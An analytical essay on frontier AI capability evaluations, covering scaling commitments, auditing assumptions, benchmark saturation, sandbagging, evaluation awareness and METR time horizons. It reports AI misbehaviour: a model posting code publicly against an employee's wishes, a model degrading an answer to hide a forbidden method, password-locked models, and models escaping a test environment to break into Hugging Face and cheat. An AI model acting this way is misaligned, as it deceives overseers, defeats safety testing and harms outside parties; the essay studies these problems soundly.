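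A test result does not oblige anyone to act. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) therefore asked for ways to verify that a developer was keeping its promises, and for protection against rushed or opaque changes to those promises. Even a sincere developer may not know whether its promise applies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that a model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it to be past a threshold. A promise to act when a model crosses a threshold does not cover such cases unless the policy also specifies whether to treat an uncertain result as a crossing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that disagreement over whether a model has crossed a threshold can block coordinated action, as similar disagreements have in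 climate negotiations. Developers also have a motive to conclude that a result is uncertain. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of a pause encourages superficial compliance.

Evaluation findings can go unused even when little is at stake. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a company that evaluated the AI agents it had deployed. The company received findings every two weeks but changed its live system only three times in five months. This suggests that it was limited more by its ability to make repairs than by a lack of information, although it may instead have been bundling many changes into each release. A commercial product is only loosely comparable to a catastrophic risk, but in both cases an evaluation is useful to the company only if it leads to a repair that the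 company would not otherwise have made.

Sometimes no adequate safeguard exists for the danger a test reveals. METR acknowledged that some abilities, such as automating AI research, might require protection far beyond anything available, and that developing it might take major scientific advances and an unpredictable amount of time. The developer would then have to pause indefinitely. Even when a safeguard exists, a small company may be unable to implement it. One person told Painter that a firm of 30 people might have to stop its research and move everyone to security.

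A safeguard on one model doesn't stop attackers from getting the same help from a competitor's model that gives it freely. METR, like Karnofsky, feared that reckless developers would race ahead of cautious ones. In 2023 it suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue scaling if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. In 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that otherwise "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

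People who followed if-then commitments closely disagree about whether a developer was ever supposed to stop alone. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant, apparently Karnofsky, wrote that all his work on these commitments had relied on government policy and had generally discussed escape clauses. Another replied that under the standard wording, developers promise to delay "if needed", and that it would be odd to read an unstated exception into that. The Carnegie primer gives both some support, since its definition contains no exception but its section on limitations proposes one.

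### Apollo Research's own assumptions

In November 2023, Apollo Research published eight assumptions behind its work and wrote that if they were wrong, auditing might not be a good use of further talent and time. Two of them concern regulation, which has to require external, independent audits and specific action when an evaluation gives cause for concern.

This is stricter than Karnofsky's plan, which begins with voluntary promises. Apollo Research expected goodwill between developers and auditors to decline as more capable systems became more dangerous and more profitable to deploy. Companies that could choose their own auditors would then tend to pick cheap ones.

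Some of the other assumptions match the conditions above. The tests can detect danger only if developers do not train their models to pass them, and Apollo Research also counted on progress in interpretability. The condition that a safeguard works corresponds to its assumption that alignment is possible for AI systems of roughly the current kind. It also assumed that few rivals would matter, because only a handful of organisations would be able to build the most powerful systems. Auditing a larger number would be much harder.

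Two assumptions have no counterpart in Karnofsky's example. The first is that a model cannot escape during training, before anyone has audited it. In his example the danger comes from a malicious user, but Apollo Research also feared the model itself. The second is that audits are affordable and quick enough to keep up with changes in the models. If future systems keep learning after deployment, a single test before release will soon be out of date.

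Apollo Research also argued that audits reduce risk even if they catch only some flaws. Whether that is true depends on what people do when an audit finds nothing.

### An invented calculation

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a new AI model has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous. A dangerous model causes harm of 100, and a safeguard halves this to 50. Without a test, the developer adopts the safeguard with probability 0.2, out of general caution. Expected harm is

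0.1 × (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100) = 9.0.

Now the developer adds a test that detects 70% of dangerous models. After an alarm, the developer adopts the safeguard with probability 0.6, but an all-clear makes it less cautious and the probability drops to 0.1. A dangerous model now gets the safeguard with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and expected harm falls to 7.75.

Suppose the test is the same, but adoption after an alarm stays at 0.2, the level expected without a test. The chance of a safeguard is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, and expected harm is 9.15, which is worse than with no test. This is because alarms don't increase adoption, while all-clears lower it to 0.1. Expected harm would be the same with or without the test if adoption after an alarm were about 0.24.

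| Detection rate | Adoption after an alarm | Adoption after an all-clear | Chance that a dangerous model gets the safeguard | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 0.20 | 9.00 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 7.75 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 9.15 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 7.00 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 9.00 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 7.60 |

A supporter and a critic of the bet could use the same calculation and agree about the test's accuracy, but still disagree about whether to run the test because they expect different responses to an alarm and an all-clear. If the response to alarms is weak, even a perfect test only brings expected harm back to 9.0. If the response is strong, with adoption at 0.6 after an alarm and 0.1 after an all-clear, even a poor test reduces expected harm, provided it catches more than one dangerous model in five.

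In the case where harm falls to 7.75, raising the detection rate by ten percentage points would reduce expected harm by a further 0.25. Raising adoption after an alarm by ten points would reduce it by 0.35. With these numbers, a funder would do better to work on how companies respond to alarms, provided that raising adoption by a point costs no more than raising detection by a point. Nobody knows these costs, and philanthropists may find it much easier to fund a better test than to change what a company does with the result.

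Apollo Research's argument that partial detection is enough holds if an all-clear leaves the developer as cautious as before. In that case, the test cannot do harm unless alarms reduce caution. The worry about false reassurance is that developers will become less cautious after an all-clear. Barnett and Thiergart propose a rule that would prevent this. Regulators would halt development after an alarm, and also whenever a developer could not justify the assumptions behind an all-clear to outside experts. They think nobody can currently justify many of those assumptions, so their rule might halt a good deal of development immediately. It would then lose much of its appeal to people who doubt the danger.

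### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts only harm from dangerous models, so it leaves out the burden of false alarms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that evaluations which are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Suppose the invented test also gives an alarm for 10% of harmless models. Of every 100 models, the 10 dangerous ones set off 7 alarms and the 90 harmless ones set off 9, so most alarms are false. A developer that notices this may stop responding to alarms, which pushes adoption down towards the break-even point. However, because of the all-clears, only 13 or 14 of the harmless models would get a safeguard they didn't need, compared with 18 without the test.

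The calculation also ignores what people other than the developer learn from the result. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, values evaluations mainly because they help direct scarce researchers and grants towards the most serious threats. On that view, a test can be worth running even if the company ignores the result, since it may lead someone else to build a safeguard for later models. Exaggerated results, however, would draw people away from more serious problems and damage the field's credibility.

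Finally, the calculation leaves out rival developers. Suppose that attackers can often turn to an unprotected competitor, so that one developer's safeguard reduces total harm by only 10% instead of half. Expected harm is then 9.8 without the test and 9.55 with the test and a strong response, a reduction one-fifth as large as before. If a pause let a more reckless developer take the lead, the safeguard could increase total harm, and a more accurate test would make things worse by triggering it more often. The gain could also be larger than calculated if competitors copied the safeguard or a regulator required all of them to adopt it.

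## How much can capability tests establish?

In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of capability evaluations, warned that they were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". It gave three reasons. Benchmarks for dangerous abilities were too easy and covered only some of the risks. The science was immature, so evaluators could describe what a model did but struggled to predict what it would do with better tools, or what the next model would do. Outside evaluators had limited access to models, and Open Philanthropy expected that access to shrink as companies tightened security.

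Its main request was for tests hard enough to rule risks in, where a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many existing tests, like Karnofsky's easy questions about chemistry and biology, could at best rule risks out. Once models pass the easy tests, and until someone builds hard ones, developers are in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone, where they can't show either that their models are safe or that they are dangerous.

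In its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy looked for tasks that would take an expert several hours, but in the 2025 call it wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts and take days or more. It was particularly interested in AI research, quick mastery of unfamiliar adversarial situations, undermining human oversight, and cyberoffence. Open Philanthropy preferred direct tests of a dangerous ability to tests of general skill, so it favoured a hacking benchmark over a programming one. Ideally, the hacking benchmark would cover every stage of an attack and compare the model with particular kinds of attacker. Open Philanthropy also offered to fund research on evaluation itself, such as whether cheap tests predict the results of expensive ones, and how much fine-tuning or better software raises a score.

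### Why failure proves less than success

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the tools, prompts and time evaluators gave it. In a second 2024 paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluator has brought out a model's full ability.

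A capability test can badly underestimate a model. On a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common programming flaw that lets an attacker overwrite a program's memory. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model different software tools, and it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each and all of them with repeated attempts.

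Repeating a test many times does not show how a model would perform under other conditions. If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, its success rate under the test conditions is probably below 10%, but that estimate does not apply to someone using the model with better software.

A model can also become more capable after its release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote before February 2025, suggests testing again when a developer adds web search, lets the model take in more text or allows customers to fine-tune it. New agent software from outsiders or a new way around the model's safeguards would also be a reason to retest. The institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out the capabilities that a well-motivated attacker might. It also thought the science "too nascent" for evaluators to certify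 a system as safe.

Evaluators can also miss a danger they didn't test for. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. According to the 2024 paper, a language model trained partly on genomic data might identify biological threats that no human has considered. Anthropic had a related problem with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The company began using early versions internally without knowing how recklessly they could act in long sessions on networked computers, because such sessions were hard to imitate in its automated tests. While preparing code for an employee, one version posted it on a public website against the employee's wishes. Those were tests of behaviour, but a capability test can miss an ability for the same reason.

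How thorough the tests must be depends on who might do the harm. To rule out misuse, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without refusal training, or by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task, while the public gets only a monitored service. They lose most of that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and they may have no advantage over a state with classified expertise. If the danger is a misaligned model acting on its own, evaluators would have to find everything the model could find for itself.

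*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* calls these limits fundamental. That seems right for autonomous systems but too strong for misuse, where the paper acknowledges that adequate testing is possible in principle. A developer can act without knowing a model's exact maximum capability if it leaves a large enough safety margin, and researchers can measure how much scores tend to rise with better tools. The jump from 5% to 71% suggests the margin would have to be very large. The required margin may shrink, because developers increasingly train models to work as agents, and such models may depend less on specialised software. The paper also mentions this possibility, as a very uncertain prediction.

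### The assumptions behind a clean result

In their first paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart set out what a developer must assume to treat a clean test result as evidence of safety. For an existing model, they list three assumptions and consider whether anyone could justify them.

| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps, though well-resourced attackers make it hard | Much harder, since the model may notice routes that humans do not |
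| A model that fails the substitute task would also fail the dangerous one | Perhaps, with enough knowledge of the field | Unclear how, since the model may succeed by an inhuman method |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities | Perhaps, if they have better access than attackers | Unclear how, since they would have to reach the model's true limit |

Developers also use tests of current models to decide whether to train the next one. This requires four more assumptions, along with versions of the same three for future dangers and their warning signs. Warning signs must appear before the dangerous ability does, and the gap must be large enough for evaluators to notice them. Evaluators must track everything that makes models better, including data, algorithms and computing power, and their forecasts must be accurate. Of these four, only the tracking looks feasible to Barnett and Thiergart,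 especially if regulators require developers to report honestly. Forecasters could earn trust through a good track record, but they don't have one yet, and there may be few generations of models left in which to build one.

The list is useful even to people who reject the paper's rule for halting development, because it shows how much of a safety claim depends on judgements that can't be derived from any score.

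### Benchmarks that models outgrew

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Two benchmarks that Open Philanthropy funded through its 2023 call show how quickly this can happen.

*Cybench* (2024) contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions. The first human solution took two minutes on the easiest and more than six hours on some of the hard ones. In one set of early results, which gave partial credit for steps within each exercise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.94 out of 40 and GPT-4o scored 16.82. In April 2026, Anthropic ran 35 of the exercises ten times each on Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded every time. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark, then 20 months old, was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most advanced models.

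A perfect score on Cybench doesn't show that a model could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy pointed out in 2025 that the benchmark measures a precursor of the most dangerous hacking skills. It doesn't directly test whether a model can find the kind of previously unknown flaw that elite attackers use.

Rodriques (2024) announced *LAB-Bench*, a set of 2,457 questions designed to measure whether models could do the tasks of biological research, whereas most science benchmarks tested knowledge. By the end of that year, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of five categories. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 models had come close to the maximum, or scored above humans, in several parts of the original benchmark. These included questions about planning gene-cloning experiments, which had been very hard at launch, although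 the human scores on them come with caveats.

Experts also misjudged FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's expectation that the problems would resist AI "for several years at least". When the benchmark launched in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. A couple of months later, OpenAI reported 25.2% for its o3 model. The figures are not strictly comparable, because o3 used much more computing power per problem, and OpenAI ran the test itself and had access to the benchmark. Still, the jump shows that scores on a hard benchmark may rise with little warning.

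Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a similar finding from Stanford's AI Index, that evaluations meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months. METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete has also hit a ceiling. New tests keep appearing, including one for offensive hacking that the testing company Irregular released in June 2026. This makes benchmarks a recurring expense for funders. Cybench and LAB-Bench informed government testing while models still failed many of their tasks, so the grants were useful, but only for a year or two.

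### What does a high biology score measure?

Hard tests can still measure the wrong thing. LAB-Bench illustrates this problem of construct validity, because its successor tests similar skills in a more realistic form.

The original benchmark was simplified in several ways to suit the models of 2024 and to make grading easy. In one category, a model received an image of a scientific figure, a question about it and a choice of answers. A working biologist has to find the right paper and figure, and has no list of answers to choose from. For LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues removed the multiple choice and wrote three versions of these tasks, in which the model gets the figure, gets the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself. Scores fell with each step closer to real work. The cloning questions changed even more. They used to ask about one aspect of an experiment, but now ask for a complete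 procedure, which software checks in simulation.

On the types of task that both benchmarks cover, accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new one, depending on the model. The same models therefore look close to expert level on the older benchmark and well below it on the new one. The older scores accurately measured how well models could read a figure or pick an answer, but not how well they could do research.

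The lower scores are not reassuring either. Web search and the ability to run code raised many of them substantially, and an attacker could give a model both. Some of GPT-5.2 Pro's scores were artificially low because its interface did not accept the necessary file types. LABBench2 omits laboratory work, as Laurent and colleagues acknowledge, and that may be where a would-be attacker fails. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a task score does not show how close anyone is to causing harm. For instance, non-experts with an AI model wrote better plans for recovering a virus in one study, but a separate laboratory trial found no significant benefit.

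### When models recognise a test

Errors can come from the model as well as from the test or the evaluator. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

In 2025, developers began to see clearly that models can recognise when they are being tested. In Apollo Research's tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs. OpenAI and Apollo Research also tried training models not to act covertly. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), covert behaviour fell, but the models became more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, and a lower rate of bad behaviour in testing cannot by itself show how much.

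Newer models still voice such suspicions. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. This doesn't show a decline from the earlier figure, because the tests differ and a model may recognise a test without saying so. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and real use and asked them which were tests, rather than relying on what they volunteered. All scored well above chance. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 76% of the time, and the best about 89%. Among each company's models, the newest did best. The study measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

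The main worry about capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Models can do badly on selected subjects when told to, and some have underperformed strategically without being told. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes methods of detecting this as underdeveloped, and borrows a check from clinics that examine people who may be faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test scores at chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person is deliberately avoiding the correct answers. When researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the clinical check may not catch them.

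Fine-tuning is a more promising remedy. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then used fine-tuning to recover the ability without the password. This works efficiently, but it requires examples of the task done successfully. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that nobody can provide such examples for attacks no human has thought of.

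One small example of a model degrading its own answer comes from real use, during internal testing at Anthropic. An early version of Mythos Preview obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. The company found cover-ups of this general kind in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, and here the model was hiding a broken rule, not a dangerous skill. None of this evidence shows that a released model concealed a dangerous ability from its testers, but it does make a low score harder to trust than when models could not tell a test from real work.

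Models can also score too high by cheating. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they found information that helped them cheat. A score obtained that way doesn't measure how well the models can do the intended task, though the break-in is very good evidence that they can hack.

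### What the tests caught

Critics of evaluations do not generally want developers to stop testing. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably run the tests even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, so long as they don't present the results as proof of safety. The alternative is to rely on expert intuition, and Tao's estimate for FrontierMath shows that even a leading expert can misjudge a specific ability.

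Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest example in favour of capability tests. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made those flaws into a standard test with 250 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded far more reliably. It could use four distinct flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not consistently. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so success fell short of a real attack on a Firefox user. In external testing, the model also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done so. Anthropic restricted access to vetted partners because of these abilities.

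In the same testing, the model failed a simulation of an industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. These failures are weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because its results were still improving when it reached the cap on how much text it could process. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* later reported that a new Claude Mythos had completed every simulation in the AI Security Institute's own set. In June 2026 Anthropic released its next model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, again citing its powerful capabilities.

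Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), they argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. This could mean that Anthropic overreacted or that GPT-5.5 also deserved more concern, and the scores alone cannot show which. But the working attacks on real software would be hard to dismiss in the same way.

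These results partly vindicate the 2025 call. Difficult, realistic tests showed that a serious ability was present, and by then Cybench could add little evidence. But much of the useful evidence came from a developer's own work and from private simulations, so it is less clear that philanthropically funded benchmarks were decisive.

### Which conclusions hold now

A model's success on a realistic task is evidence that it has at least that ability, provided evaluators have checked for cheating and leaked answers. Tests can also show that one model is better than another under the same conditions. Comparisons across published reports are less reliable. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it found that it had been marking some correct Cybench solutions as wrong, so its new scores for older models may not match those it had published before.

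The most advanced models now pass easy tests in areas such as hacking, so these tests can reassure people only about weaker models. When an advanced model does fail a test, the result is reassuring only about the version, tools and threats that evaluators examined.

In 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview could replace its own researchers. The model did very well on research tasks defined well enough to grade, but Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic said the most significant factor in this judgement was its staff's daily experience of working with the model, and acknowledged that outsiders would find the basis for the judgement hard to see.

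## Did measurement settle disagreements about how fast AI is advancing?

Open Philanthropy wanted a scale that would rise gradually as models improved and that both sceptical and worried experts would accept. METR's time horizon has come closest. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long skilled people take to do the task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the idea of comparing models to people in this way. Their chart of time horizons starts with GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of about two seconds.

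### How METR gets the number

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another takes nearly an hour and involves working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a program to do it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it thirty times faster.

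METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on its tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. METR set each task's length to the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. It left out failed attempts, and only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded in the two sets that contain the longer tasks. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.

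Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Because models fail more often on longer tasks, METR could fit a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. METR fits h and β to the model's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The larger β is, the more steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

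*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's estimates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve. The odds of success are four to one at 25 minutes and even at 2 hours 17 minutes, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about 43%. The curve therefore predicts that GPT-5 will succeed in about 66% of attempts at a one-hour task and about 26% at an eight-hour task.

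People often misread the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

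The human times also come from people new to the task, so a two-hour task in METR's measurements is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the code may be much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

### What the chart shows

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but improved on them about as quickly as on the others. Kwa and colleagues trusted the growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon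 together.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. METR attributed most such differences to the new tasks and to chance. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the January values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat too high. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide interval.

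| Model | Release or announcement | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
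| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The growth rate depends on the trend line's start date. With the January values, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the slowest of these rates, horizons would grow between three- and fourfold a year. At the fastest, they would grow about seventeenfold.

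The assumed doubling time makes a large difference to forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, which is about five doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. If each doubling takes 196 days, models will reach a working month in the summer of 2028, and if each takes 89 days, they will reach it in February 2027. Two people can therefore accept every point on METR's chart and still disagree by a year and a half about when this will happen, though both would expect it soon.

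### Forecasts that moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI systems fully automate coding and then reach superintelligence, both in 2027. The group's graph of 80% horizons let readers check the scenario against METR's results. When GPT-5 came out, a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the graph showed the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, which the commenter took as strong evidence against the forecast.

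In early 2026, AI Futures Project assessed its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on the scenario's graph, but the graph contained an error. Growth was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model that was supposed to have produced the graph's curve, so the same measurements supported the model but counted against the published curve.

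The group's timelines lengthened over 2025. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The group's newer forecasting model also relies heavily on time horizons.

By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, who had drafted Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks and now works at METR, came to expect faster progress. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. She did not take that figure literally because its confidence interval was wide, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

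These are successes for the timelines route. Forecasters wrote down predictions and then learned where they were wrong from a measurement someone else had made. But Kokotajlo and Cotra were already worried about AI, and they were correcting their dates within a largely shared view of the future. Open Philanthropy had hoped to bring such people closer to the sceptics.

### The chart runs out of tasks

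To estimate a long horizon, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the model. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. On 8 May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Other benchmarks had saturated in the same way, but this one was supposed to remain useful for longer.

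Cheating is another difficulty. METR looks for runs in which a model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. In June 2026, METR got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating. By then the chart could no longer show whether progress in 2026 was faster or slower than before, which was what forecasters most wanted to know.

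METR returned to the problem in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

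A different method may avoid the need to time people on very long tasks. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares two models on a single task, so it can't replace the chart. But it measures how much a model helps people do research, which matters more for some forecasts than what the model can do alone.

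### Two years of progress in one

The measurement that changed forecasts most in 2026 was a benchmark index rather than a time horizon. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The investigation used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI itself.

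At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had been 2029. He now wrote that the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better ones, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, by then a member of OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected these reactions and found that some more sceptical observers had partly changed their minds.

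A sceptic of intelligence explosions told readers that the report "is missing too much", because Anthropic had removed the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. Cotra, who was alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

People who already expected rapid progress disagreed about the report too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it contained little news, since the companies had been reporting much the same about themselves. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, and contrasted this with the AI Futures Project's view. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline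 scenario when it was only a possibility.

### Do the tests worry only the worried?

Some supporters of evaluations think that many tests can't persuade anyone new. A model that breaks into computers alarms almost everybody, but one that does machine-learning research mainly alarms people who already believe that automated research could lead to catastrophe. On this view, a rising time horizon gives sceptics no reason for concern, because they doubt that better software work leads to danger.

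The reactions in November mostly fit this objection, because the people whose views shifted most had been worried for years. There were some partial exceptions. The objection also applies less well to the pace of progress than to the danger. A sceptic can be unmoved by the risk and still have to admit that models now complete software tasks they could not attempt in 2023. The New York Times has compared METR's trend to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, so the trend's influence reached well beyond people who fear extinction.

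The same critics also object that measurements can make guesses look objective. A forecast of transformative AI involves so many choices that the forecaster can get nearly any answer, and a precise test result may hide this. The critics would prefer simple tests, which leave less room to choose a convenient method, and scales that give information over several orders of magnitude. METR's time horizon does well on range, since it runs from seconds to hours.

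METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can check how much its choices matter. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, did this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR assumes in its formula that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the curve and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI systems than a two-minute one. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on the chart. They also noted that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

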